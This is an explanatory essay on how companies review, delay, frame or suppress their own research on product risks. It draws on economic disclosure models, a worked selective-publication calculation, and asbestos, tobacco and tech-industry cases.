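# Corporate Pre-Publication Review and the Publication of Research on Product Risks

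## How companies review research before publication

In pre-publication review, a company examines research done by its own scientists, or by outside scientists it sponsors, and can approve, change, delay or stop its release. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) write in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that scientists in the technology industry generally need this approval to publish, and that they work under extensive non-disclosure agreements. Much of the process is routine, such as when a colleague spots a wrong figure or a lawyer notices a customer's name in an appendix.

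Pre-publication review matters more when the research produces a risk finding, meaning a result suggesting that a product harms, or could harm, its users or others. The company then decides whether to make the finding public, and it has a financial interest in that decision. Often nobody outside the company could produce the same result. AI developers know which safety problems arose while they built a model and how it performed on their internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that much of this stays undisclosed. Policymakers then have to write rules without this information.

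### One study, six stages

Company staff can step in long before there is a finished manuscript to review. In a hypothetical case, a researcher at a company whose chatbot is popular with teenagers suspects that long late-night conversations are making them lose sleep. Her study will pass through six stages: choice of question, design, data collection, analysis, writing and release.

A researcher's manager decides whether she may spend three months on a question, and lawyers or policy staff may want a say before she starts. In 2020 Google began asking researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing topics such as face analysis or categorisations of race, gender or political affiliation, according to a Reuters investigation carried in Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). The list also included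 bias in Google's own services. An objection at this stage can be just a remark in a meeting, and a project dropped before it has a name leaves no file. Occasionally a record of the advice survives. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021), a review of 68 works on how eight industries have tried to influence science, reports that lawyers advised British American Tobacco against doing research in countries such as Canada, Germany and Brazil, which they saw as helpful to plaintiffs.

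At the design stage, managers and the product teams that control the data can press for one comparison over another. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials tested the drug against a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of itself. None of those comparisons can show that a competitor's drug works better. In social media research, the equivalent choice is often how long the study lasts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that many experiments ask people to leave a platform for a few weeks, although harms such as depression or extremism would build up over years and might not fade so fast. If a product manager asks researchers to study a one-week break from a chatbot, the short duration makes a finding of harm less likely, even though the manager may have an honest reason, since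 short studies cost less and teenagers who have never used a popular product are hard to find.

When a researcher needs data, privacy lawyers and security staff decide which logs she may open and whether she may ask users their age. Sometimes researchers are told not to record something. Four Meta employees allege that company lawyers gave them such instructions about children using virtual reality. A company can also end the research. Legg and colleagues recount that when a Philip Morris study of nicotine addiction in rats was producing results unfavorable to the company, it ordered the lead scientist to close his laboratory, kill the animals and never try to publish. People with no role in a study can also alter what it measures. During a collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 US election, Meta ran 63 temporary measures against harmful content on its platforms. These reduced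 the amount of such content during the study, and because the team did not disclose them at publication, the journal's reviewers could not take them into account.

A reviewer can also influence findings more subtly, by asking for a stricter or looser statistical test. Researchers commonly call a result significant when its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the product had no effect, is below 0.05. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare two studies of Facebook. One, on well-being, accepted p-values below 0.1 as evidence of benefits. The other, from the election collaboration, found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump after people left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. After the team corrected for the number of outcomes it had tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, and it reported no significant effect. The corrected result would still have met the well-being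 study's threshold. The comparison shows that the choice of threshold can determine whether a result counts as significant, but it does not establish that anyone chose one to protect the company. Researchers ordinarily make such corrections when they test many outcomes, and the two papers appeared fourteen years apart.

Communications staff and lawyers are most involved once a draft exists. In 2020, a senior manager at Google told researchers who had written a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The draft that Reuters saw raised concerns about disinformation and political polarization. The published version instead described systems that can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and the researchers had removed every reference to Google products.

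A senior person then decides whether to approve release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had put a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication, as Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) relays. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The reported purpose was to keep a competitive edge, so risk findings were not the obvious target. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) notes that laboratories decide separately how much code, data and detail to publish, and which papers to publicise, so a company can put an awkward paper online without drawing attention to it. A researcher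 whose paper is refused may also not be free to describe the result in an interview. DeepMind staff in London have objected to a non-disparagement clause that many of them signed as a condition of employment, as Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports from the Washington Post. The clause covers what staff say and is separate from the review of papers.

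Sponsors are normally involved at several stages of research, at least in medicine. In a survey of 200 industry-funded drug trials, the sponsor took part in study design in 92%, in data analysis in 73% and in reporting in 87%. Lisa Bero, who studies research bias at the University of Colorado, presented these figures at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Sponsors can take part without interfering, and a drug company's statisticians may know the data better than anyone. But readers cannot assume that the company first saw the study when it was finished.

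### Suppression, delay, framing and non-pursuit

Suppose the chatbot study finds that teenagers who talk to the bot past midnight sleep forty minutes less. The company's actions before or after this finding can keep it from readers in several ways.

Suppression means keeping a completed or partly completed risk finding from the public. For example, a company suppresses a report on sleep risks if it files the report on an internal server and refuses permission to submit it to a journal. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so it includes findings that a company had good reason to withhold.

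Delay means releasing a finding after it is ready, too late to inform some decisions. For example, a paper is ready in January, the legislature votes down a night-time limit for minors in February, and the company clears the paper in March.

Framing means changing the wording, emphasis, or choice of outcomes or comparisons so that the same data look more favourable. For example, an abstract might report that the average user sleeps normally, while the results for late-night users appear in an appendix.

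Non-pursuit means that a company doesn't start a study, or stops it early, because of what it might find. For example, a lawyer warns that plaintiffs could demand a study's sleep data in court, and the manager gives the researcher another project.

Delay, framing, non-pursuit and suppression overlap. An indefinite delay is suppression, even if nobody decided to withhold the research. Omitting an unfavorable outcome from a paper frames the findings and suppresses that outcome. Philip Morris's order to the rat laboratory was both non-pursuit and suppression, since it stopped the experiments and forbade the scientist to publish the results he already had.

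Non-pursuit is the hardest to identify because its definition depends on why the research was dropped. Suppose the researcher begins a pilot with forty teenagers and her manager stops it after three weeks. Half of the participants kept forgetting to wear their sleep trackers, so a full study on the same plan would have wasted money, and stopping was scientifically sound. But the early results also looked bad, and the manager had seen them. He may not know which reason led him to stop the pilot. It helps to check whether the company fixed the tracker problem and tried again.

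### The reasons companies give

Companies defend review on grounds of accuracy, privacy, trade secrets, legal exposure and misuse. Accuracy is the least controversial, since a second reader catches mistakes. Privacy matters because product data describe real people, and Meta has said that any deletion of research material about children would have been to protect minors. Google's standard review looked for trade secrets. Its internal page on sensitive topics warned that seemingly harmless projects could raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues, and researchers removed a passage on possible legal violations from their paper on an AI system that reproduced personal data and copyrighted text. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) illustrates the risk of misuse with work on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand deliberate attempts to trick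 it. Some of that work could teach attackers how to defeat the defences. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) expects most AI companies to have policies on publishing hazardous research, but to keep them private. Details of a company's internal safeguards could both help an attacker and embarrass the company, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) observes, and developers may be reluctant to release stress-test results that point to weak protections. Outsiders cannot easily tell which concern is behind a refusal to publish, because the outcome is the same.

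### Where buried research fits in a longer chain

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the burying of internal research as one way an industry can influence what science knows about it. In their account, regulation usually begins when someone notices a possible harm or predicts one. Researchers then have to show that the industry's conduct causes the harm, and others propose remedies and gather evidence on whether these would work and what they would cost. A company that stands to lose from regulation can act at each of these steps.

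A company is often the first to notice a risk from its product, so withholding a finding can stop knowledge of the risk before it reaches anyone else. Asbestos producers saw lung disease among their own workers. Exxon's scientists made accurate projections of global warming in the late 1970s. Technology companies may notice risks even sooner, because their products record users' behaviour and the companies analyse those records every day to improve the products.

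If outsiders still grow suspicious, the company can publish only its favourable studies or choose designs unlikely to detect harm. It can also fund academics whose methods already tend to favour it, without interfering in their work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection, and it can bias the literature without any funded scientist doing anything wrong. The company can cut off access to data, as X did when it told some researchers to delete what they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Or it can give selected researchers access on its own terms. Meta had to approve every experimental design in the election collaboration, and the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". These methods work better together, because few people can contradict the studies a company publishes once it has withheld its other findings and restricted its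 data.

The paper is a perspective piece that argues from cases, and it is stronger on how influence works than on how common it is. It infers from leaks that a much larger volume of suppressed research exists, and that technology companies "routinely" detect harm and keep quiet. But the leaks it cites come mostly from Meta, and employees leak what alarms them, so these few cases show that suppression happens but not how often.

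### The missing denominator

To calculate how often a company's studies find harm, outsiders would need to know about every study it began, but they see only the ones it published. Suppose a company has published ten studies of its product, and one found harm. If it began only those ten, 10% found harm. If it also began twenty others that found harm and shelved them, the true figure is 21 out of 30, or 70%.

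The same gap makes favorable results hard to interpret. Facebook employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell after the platform removed several key accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of an intervention that failed, and they think it unlikely that the company succeeded on its first attempt, but they cannot check. When someone does obtain the full list of studies, the evidence can look quite different. Bero and her collaborators used internal company documents to examine 19 industry-sponsored trials of gabapentin for nerve pain and found that seven had never been published. This is selective publication, in which a study's chance of being published depends on the direction of its result. It is visible only across a set of studies, since each paper may be free of errors.

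The number of published papers on a topic does not show how much research companies have done on it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found only six papers from corporate AI laboratories on behavioural topics in its sample, and none on addiction. Researchers at those companies may not have studied addiction, or they may have studied it and been unable to publish.

Non-pursuit is harder still to detect, because there may be no study to find. Legg and colleagues' review found documented cases of industries controlling the reporting of unfavourable research or suppressing it in all eight sectors, but of preventing risky research, or doing it in secret, in only four. Legg and colleagues warn that a blank in their table means they found no evidence, not that nothing happened. Four out of eight is about what one would expect if the practice were equally common in every sector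 but left fewer traces. In technology companies, it is also unclear what should count as a study. A drug trial has a protocol and a start date, but an analyst can query last month's usage logs, dislike the answer and close the window without either.

Different kinds of evidence supply different parts of the count. Internal documents released by courts can show who stopped a study and why, but only for companies that have been sued. Comparing regulators' files with journals comes closest to a full count of the studies conducted, but it depends on a law requiring companies to file them. Contracts show what a company may do to a paper, but little about how often it does so. Witnesses under oath can describe unrecorded conversations, though memory and grievance may affect their accounts. Press reports cover recent events sooner, usually through unnamed sources. Comparisons of sponsored and independent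 research can show that results differ by funder but, as Bero told the workshop, not how the difference arises. Researchers can also use formal models, without access to the company, to work out which findings it would choose to disclose given what it stands to gain or lose. These models can cover even studies that left no trace, provided that their assumptions about the company are right.

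## What economic models and experiments predict about disclosure

Economists argue that a company might publish bad news about its own product even when no law requires it. If buyers treat silence as a bad sign, a firm that keeps quiet may look worse than it is, and disclosing can correct that. Pre-publication review makes some of the argument's several assumptions about firms and buyers hard to satisfy.

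### The unravelling argument

Suppose three kinds of portable heater look identical but differ in fire risk. Equal numbers of firms make each kind, and every firm has tested its heater. Buyers who knew the risk would pay $90 for a low-risk heater, $60 for a medium-risk one and $30 for a high-risk one. A firm can publish its test result or withhold it, but cannot fake it.

If every firm keeps quiet, buyers cannot tell the heaters apart and pay the average, $60. The low-risk firms could get $90 by publishing, so they publish. Buyers then infer that a silent firm makes a medium-risk or high-risk heater, and they pay $45, the average of those two. The medium-risk firms could get $60 by publishing, so they publish too. Only the high-risk firms remain silent, and buyers pay them $30, the same as if they had published. Economists call this process unravelling.

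Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that full disclosure does not require competition. He considered a single seller with no repeat customers, the case in which he thought a seller had the most reason to mislead. In his example, a box can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says it holds at least six, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, if a heater's maker says only that it "meets the fire standard", buyers should assume that it barely does.

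Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result in a model where a salesman holds several pieces of data and can report or conceal each one. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Both economists assumed that the seller knows the product's quality and cannot lie about it, that buyers know the seller has this information, and that disclosure costs nothing. Grossman concluded that under these conditions a law requiring disclosure was unnecessary and might do harm, because firms afraid of lawsuits would give buyers too much irrelevant detail. But he told readers to treat that conclusion "with extreme caution", because unravelling would fail if disclosure were costly. He also noted that disclosure laws seem most useful when buyers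 have no idea what to ask. For example, a parent who hasn't considered that a chatbot might affect sleep wouldn't think to ask the company for its research on sleep.

### When buyers cannot tell whether a firm has a finding

Milgrom acknowledged that the buyers in his model had the unusual power to verify a seller's statement that "I have reported everything I know." He suggested studying the case where nobody could check how much data the seller had, but did not pursue it.

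Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. In his model, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises it, a sender may have no evidence, and a sender who has some can pretend to have none. Unravelling then fails because nobody can prove that they lack evidence.

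Suppose, in the heater example, that only half the firms of each kind have tested their heaters, and buyers cannot tell which. An untested heater is worth $60 on average. The silent group now contains all the untested firms and the high-risk firms that have tested, so it has three untested heaters for every one whose maker knows it is high-risk. Buyers pay the average value of that mixture, $52.50. Firms that know their heaters are medium-risk still publish, since $60 is more than $52.50. But a firm that knows its heater is high-risk gains $22.50 on each sale by keeping quiet.

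The gain depends on how many firms are really ignorant:

| Share of firms that have not tested | Price of a silent firm's heater | Gain to a high-risk firm from hiding its test |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30.00 | $0 |
| 10% | $37.50 | $7.50 |
| 50% | $52.50 | $22.50 |
| 90% | $58.93 | $28.93 |

Hiding a bad result is profitable even when nine in ten firms have tested their products. It is most profitable in a new industry where few companies have studied the risk, because buyers there have good reason to think that a silent company doesn't know about it.

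Costs can also stop unravelling. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises the standard result that firms below some threshold of quality withhold when disclosure is costly. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out that the cost has to outweigh the benefit of disclosing. In the earlier example where every firm has tested, suppose that publishing costs a firm $10 a heater in legal work and lost trade secrets. A medium-risk firm would keep $50 after publishing, which is more than the $45 that buyers pay if it stays silent, so it publishes. If publishing cost $20, the firm would keep only $40 and may prefer to stay silent. Buyers who assume the worst of every silent firm would then misjudge this one, which withheld a middling finding because of the cost of publishing.

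Unravelling also requires that buyers care about the risk. In these models, a bad finding costs the company money because buyers would pay less if they knew about it. If a product is safe to use but fumes from the factory harm the neighbours, customers may pay the same whatever they infer from the company's silence, so the company loses nothing by keeping quiet.

### A laboratory test of scepticism

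Even if buyers know that a firm has a finding, they still have to draw the right conclusion from the firm's silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do. In their laboratory game, a sender had private information and could choose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and receivers what they believed about undisclosed information.

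Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, at least when they did not get repeated feedback. Senders seem to have understood this, because how much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Withholding was therefore a sensible response to receivers' lack of scepticism rather than a mistake.

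In the heater market, this would mean that firms profit from hiding a bad test result even if everyone knows that every firm has tested. If buyers pay $45 for a silent firm's heater when they should pay $30, each high-risk firm gains $15 per sale.

The condition about feedback matters for product risks. A player in a laboratory can learn within minutes what a sender was hiding, but someone who buys a product that causes cancer after twenty years gets no such feedback and may never connect the illness with the product. However, real buyers can rely on journalists, doctors and consumer groups, who may be more suspicious than a volunteer in an experiment. The game tests how people interpret silence, but it cannot show how a company with lawyers and a reputation would behave.

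### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

If companies benefit from staying silent, a legislature could require them to publish what they know, but a company that must publish bad results may prefer not to look for them, which is non-pursuit. The classic models leave out this choice because, as *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) observes, they fix in advance what the sender, here the company, might know.

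Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analysed this choice. In their model, each firm makes a different product and does not know at first how much harm it causes. The firm can pay for a test that measures the harm exactly, at a price that varies across firms. Buyers know the range of possible harms but cannot see whether a firm has tested. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes find out, because it can subpoena documents and compel testimony. They also assume that no private auditor can certify a firm's ignorance.

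The heater prices illustrate the incentive to test. Under voluntary disclosure, when half the firms have tested, a firm that hasn't tested sells its heaters at $52.50. A firm that tests is equally likely to find low, medium or high risk. It sells at $90 if the risk is low, at $60 if it is medium, and at $52.50 if it is high and the firm withholds the result. The average is $67.50, so testing is worth $15 a heater. If testing costs less than that for half the firms, those firms will test.

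Suppose the law requires every firm to publish any test it has, and the state can enforce this. Buyers can safely assume that a silent firm has not tested, so they pay it $60. A firm that tests will sell at $90, $60 or $30, which also averages $60. Testing no longer raises the price a firm can expect, so no firm pays for it. Half of the $15 that firms previously gained from testing came from being able to hide a bad result. The other half came from buyers' suspicion of untested firms, which the duty to publish removes.

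The effect is less extreme in Polinsky and Shavell's full model. A firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price, so testing keeps some value even under a duty to disclose. But they prove that testing is always worth less under the duty than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms test. They also find that firms probably test too little under the duty. If demand is linear, a firm's gain from testing is half of society's gain.

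Polinsky and Shavell mainly conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers all the information firms have, but firms collect more information when disclosure is voluntary. Some of them then learn that their product is safer than buyers thought and say so, which helps people who would otherwise have avoided it. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which rule is better.

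Voluntary disclosure in this model has limited benefit for anyone concerned with risk findings, because firms publish the extra good news and withhold the worst results. A hidden result could still help the public if, for example, a company that discovered a fire risk redesigned its heater without telling anyone. The model leaves this out because Polinsky and Shavell's firms choose how carefully to manufacture the product before they learn how harmful it is.

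#### Liability

The result also depends on who pays for the harm. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Polinsky and Shavell assume that courts set the right standard and that firms meet it to avoid paying. Buyers then bear the remaining losses, and the conflict between disclosure and testing is the same as before.

Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk, so voluntary and mandatory disclosure have the same effect. A firm that tests its product includes the expected payments in the price, so a dangerous product is more expensive even if the firm publishes nothing. If buyers can also reduce the danger themselves, for example by taking a drug with food, the firm has a reason to disclose even bad news, because their precautions reduce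 the compensation it owes. Grossman found that a full warranty works similarly, since it makes buyers indifferent to the product's quality.

This solution works only if courts compensate victims fully. Investigators may be able to trace a living room fire to a heater, but a person whose illness has several possible causes will find it harder to prove which product was responsible. A company that expects to pay for only some of the harm still benefits when buyers don't know about the risk.

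The model also leaves out the possibility that plaintiffs will use a company's research against it, as British American Tobacco's lawyers feared. A company facing that legal risk in addition to the price of a test may decide not to run the test, even where no law requires it to disclose the results.

#### Requiring companies to test

Polinsky and Shavell accept that if the government could perfectly control what firms investigate, it should make them disclose the results. But they argue that regulators don't know enough to require the right tests. When they wrote, American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not to test them for a heavier rider or check how long the cables last. Mattress makers had to expose their products to a flame and measure fire resistance over 30 minutes, but did not have to test whether the smoke was toxic. A duty to test only covers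 questions that regulators have already thought of, and the company may be the only one able to identify others.

A different reply is that companies learn some things without deciding to test. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms know nothing particular about their products until they pay to find out. But a technology company needs records of users' behaviour to run its business, so a disclosure duty is unlikely to make it stop collecting them, although it might discourage an employee from analysing them for signs of harm. The chilling effect should therefore be strongest for expensive studies whose only purpose is to measure a risk, and weaker for problems that show up in ordinary work.

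### How filtering changes an average

A simple calculation shows how far selective publication can mislead readers.

A risk ratio divides the rate of harm among people who use a product by the rate among people who don't. Statisticians usually work with its logarithm because estimates of the logarithm scatter more evenly around the true value. Suppose the true log risk ratio is 0.20, a risk ratio of about 1.22, so the rate of harm is about 22% higher among users. The company conducts its studies honestly, but their estimates vary, following a normal distribution around 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The company releases only the estimates below 0.20, half of the total.

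In a normal distribution, the values below the middle lie 0.798 standard deviations below it on average. The average published estimate is therefore

0.20 − 0.20 × 0.798 ≈ 0.04

which corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.04. Readers see 4% more harm when the true figure is 22%, although nobody has altered a number in any paper. Nearly a third of the published studies would even suggest that the product reduces harm, compared with about a sixth of all the studies the company ran.

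Combining the published studies makes the problem worse. Suppose the company ran twenty studies and released ten. A reader who pooled ten typical results in the standard way would get a 95% confidence interval of about 0.92 to 1.18, which excludes the true value. Pooling more studies would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

A partial filter would also lower the average. If the company released every estimate below 0.20 and half of those above it, the average released estimate would correspond to a risk ratio of about 1.16.

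A reader who knew the company's rule could correct for it by adding 0.16 to the published average. Milgrom described a similar situation, in which a buyer has time to take in only some of a salesman's results, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer knows how many results there are in total and assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he has seen. Journal readers usually don't know how many results there are.

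### Choosing whom to fund

A company can also shift the average by funding scientists whose methods already tend to produce results that favour it, a practice called industrial selection. *Experimentation by industrial selection* (2017) uses a formal model and examples from the history of medicine to show that this requires only that scientists use different methods and the profession rewards merit.

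Suppose ten laboratories study a product that does cause harm. Five use a method that detects the harm 80% of the time, and five use one that detects it 20% of the time. If each runs one study, about half of the studies will find harm. The company that makes the product then funds the laboratories with the less sensitive method to run three studies each. Now about seven of the twenty studies, or 35%, find harm, even though every scientist uses the method she already believed in and publishes what she finds. If universities hire and promote people who publish a lot, the less sensitive method will also spread to new laboratories.

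*Experimentation by industrial selection* concludes that independent funding can make the problem worse unless it comes with further restrictions. This could happen with the ten laboratories, for example, if a public funder awarded grants in proportion to published studies. Three quarters of its money would then go to the laboratories the company had chosen.

A company can even influence policy using studies it had no part in. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) describes simulations of scientists comparing two actions, one of which is better. Policy makers start out doubting the better action and learn from some or all of the scientists. A propagandist watches every scientist and passes on to the policy makers only the results that favour the worse action. These results are genuine, because experiments sometimes give misleading results by chance. The propagandist wants the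 public to believe something different from what scientists have concluded.

### Why models cannot supply the frequency

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* notes a common view among philosophers that such models provide, at best, "how-possibly" information. They show that a mechanism could produce an outcome, and under what conditions, but not how often companies use it. In the heater example, the price of a heater whose maker stays silent depends on how many firms have tested, a number the model does not determine. Nor do the models determine what share of unfavourable studies a company holds back.

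Published results alone often cannot show whether a company withheld studies. An average published risk ratio of 1.04 could come from a nearly harmless product whose maker published everything, or from a product with a true ratio of 1.22 whose maker withheld the worse half of its studies. In the second case, no published estimate would be above 1.22, but the same thing would happen by chance about one time in four if there were only six studies of the nearly harmless product. To tell the two companies apart, someone would have to find out what unpublished studies they had.

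## Company documents from tobacco and asbestos litigation

Lawsuits can reveal a company's unpublished studies. Before an American civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a stage called discovery. People who said that asbestos or cigarettes had made them ill used discovery to obtain contracts, laboratory notes, draft papers and lawyers' letters. Insiders leaked other documents.

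### Tumours in the Saranac mice

In 1936 nine asbestos companies agreed to fund research at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, which specialised in lung diseases caused by dust. Their contract made the results the companies' "property" and allowed publication only "if deemed desirable", according to *The Saranac Coverup*, an episode of the podcast *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making*.

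The laboratory's director, the pathologist LeRoy Gardner, had mice inhale dust from chrysotile, a common form of asbestos. In 1943 he told Johns-Manville, one of the sponsors, that 81.8% of them (nine of eleven) had developed tumours. *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (Schepers, 1995) includes Gardner's handwritten notes on each animal. One mouse had a cancer that had spread to its liver and spleen, while several had a single small benign growth, and Gardner called one mass "debatable". He calculated that tumours were six times as common as in the same kind of mice in his other experiments, but he had no control group kept in clean air at the same time.

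Gardner knew this was a weakness. According to the podcast, he himself recommended leaving out the cancer data until a controlled experiment could confirm them. He asked the National Cancer Institute to fund one using mice less prone to cancer, but it declined. He died in 1946 with his monograph on asbestos unpublished.

In 1947 Vandiver Brown, Johns-Manville's chief attorney, read a summary of the findings and wrote, "This looks like dynamite." The sponsors agreed that "the reference to cancer and tumors should be deleted". One episode of the podcast dates this decision to January 1947, and another dates it to about eighteen months after Brown's remark. The later date is more likely because one sponsor accepted an invitation to bring his copy of the report to Johns-Manville on Thursday, November 11, which matches the 1948 calendar. He also wrote that the report was confidential and belonged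 to those who had paid for the experiments.

Gardner's successor Arthur Vorwald and two colleagues published a paper on the work in 1951. Schepers writes that it repeated Gardner's descriptions of the animals' lungs almost word for word, but it did not mention the mouse tumours. Kenneth Lynch, a pathologist who had reported one of the first lung cancers in a person with asbestosis, had advised the laboratory to publish Gardner's manuscript unchanged.

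The lack of a control group was a respectable reason to wait and might excuse the omission in 1951, but it does not excuse the failure to publish the controlled experiment that the laboratory then ran. Starting in 1951, it exposed 179 mice to chrysotile dust and kept 181 unexposed as controls. After 14 months, 9.5% of the exposed mice and 5.5% of the controls had tumours, a difference that could have been due to chance. By the time all the mice had died, tumours were 5.7 times as common in the exposed group. Schepers, who was director by then, says he gave this result to the sponsors and urged Vorwald to publish it, but no paper followed. According to Schepers, Vorwald's contract no longer prevented publication, and Vorwald kept quiet because he had long worked as an expert witness for asbestos companies.

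Some of this rests on Schepers's memory alone. He first visited Saranac in 1949 on behalf of the South African government and saw Gardner's slides of the mouse tumours, along with files on eleven cancers in Quebec asbestos workers. He mentioned them to officials of the Quebec industry. When he returned a month later, he says, Vorwald rebuked him and the slides were gone. He also says that Brown flew to South Africa to try to retrieve his report. Schepers was writing more than forty years later to defend Gardner against Enterline, who thought the tumours were benign growths of a kind that mice develop anyway, and nobody can settle that dispute without the slides.

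Other evidence besides Gardner's mice also linked asbestos to lung cancer. *Asbestosis and Cancer of the Lung* (1949) described an experiment by Nordmann and Sorge in which 20% of the surviving mice developed lung cancer after inhaling asbestos. For humans, *Pott and the prospects for prevention* traces the suspicion from a single case in 1935 to a 1949 report of lung cancer in 31 of 235 autopsies on people with asbestosis. Doll proved the link in 1955, when he found that heavily exposed factory workers had ten times the normal death rate from lung cancer. The sponsors withheld their result while scientists suspected the link but had not yet proved it, which probably slowed recognition of the risk.

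### How tobacco lawyers managed research

The asbestos sponsors relied on owning the results. Tobacco companies also used attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice from disclosure in court. A plaintiff can normally demand a laboratory report in discovery, but if the company's lawyers commissioned the report or received it while preparing a defence, the company can argue that it is legal material and refuse to hand it over.

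Outsiders learned how this worked from the internal documents of Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette maker, and its parent, British American Tobacco. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced a series of articles about the documents in the medical journal JAMA. The researchers received the documents from an anonymous source, Congress, and the private papers of a former British American Tobacco officer.

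*Lawyer control of internal scientific research to protect against products liability lawsuits* (Hanauer, Bero and colleagues, 1995) describes lawyers steering scientists in the companies' own laboratories away from some subjects, editing the language of reports, and having reports sent to counsel so that the company could claim privilege. British American Tobacco did much of its biological research in England. Once a report reached Brown & Williamson's scientists in Kentucky, an American plaintiff could request it, so sending it to the legal department first gave the company grounds to refuse. Lawyers also worried about reports already in the files. In 1985 a Brown & Williamson lawyer marked certain research documents on a list as "deadwood" and recommended that staff remove them from the files, box and store them, and make no notes about doing so.

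Lawyers also chose which outside research the tobacco industry funded. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) found that scientific merit played little part in the choice. Some of the money went through the Council for Tobacco Research, which the manufacturers had created and whose board they filled with their own executives. It paid for "special projects" meant to produce favourable results and witnesses for lawsuits, according to the evidence summarised in the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009). Choosing scientists for their usefulness in court is a form of industrial selection.

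Taylor's *Tobacco Lawyers and the Case For Cover-up Reform* traces the arrangement to 1964, when a committee of the companies' top lawyers took over the search for ostensibly independent researchers. A federal judge later concluded that this was an attempt to abuse privilege. Taylor also describes a 1970 letter in which an outside lawyer, David Hardy, warned Brown & Williamson about the legal risk of comments in which its own staff seemed to believe that smoking caused disease.

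A company facing lawsuits needs candid legal advice, and its lawyers cannot give it without knowing what the research found. A lawyer's name on a report is therefore weak evidence of suppression. The Brown & Williamson papers are more damaging because they show lawyers deciding what scientists should study and where to keep the results. Under the crime-fraud exception, a court can set aside attorney-client privilege if the client sought legal advice to further a crime or fraud. Similar disputes have since arisen over Meta's research.

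### Victor DeNoble's rats

In 1980 Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, to set up an animal laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. The company wanted a nicotine substitute that would have the same rewarding effect on the brain but do less harm to the heart. DeNoble gave this account under oath in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, for the US government's later case against the industry.

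To compare substitutes with nicotine, DeNoble needed to measure how rewarding rats found nicotine itself. Each rat had a tube into a vein and a choice of two levers, one that delivered nicotine and one that did nothing. At least three published studies had already tried this, but they had used food to encourage the rats, which made it hard to tell whether nicotine was the attraction. DeNoble's group left out the food and delivered each dose in three or four seconds instead of eleven to thirteen. The rats pressed the nicotine lever more and more and kept doing so, and they pressed more often when the dose was smaller. Rats that also received a drug blocking nicotine's effects in the brain did not give themselves nicotine. Rats that received a drug blocking its effects only in the rest of the body still did, so the reward came from nicotine's effects in the brain.

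DeNoble described nicotine as a weak reinforcer because rats work harder for cocaine, though he pointed out that alcohol is also a weak reinforcer in rats. He didn't think the experiment proved that nicotine was addictive. The result was one of the standard signs that a drug could be abused, and the National Institute on Drug Abuse used the same procedure to look for that sign.

In late 1982 he presented the work at headquarters in New York, where an executive asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". But the company's reviewers, who DeNoble thought included the legal department, approved his manuscript in January 1983. The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it for September. Meanwhile, lawyers had spent about six months at the laboratory reviewing and copying its records. His managers said this was because the industry was under threat of litigation.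 In July the managers told him to withdraw the paper. He remembered them saying that the work was sensitive, the timing was wrong and the company would try to publish it later.

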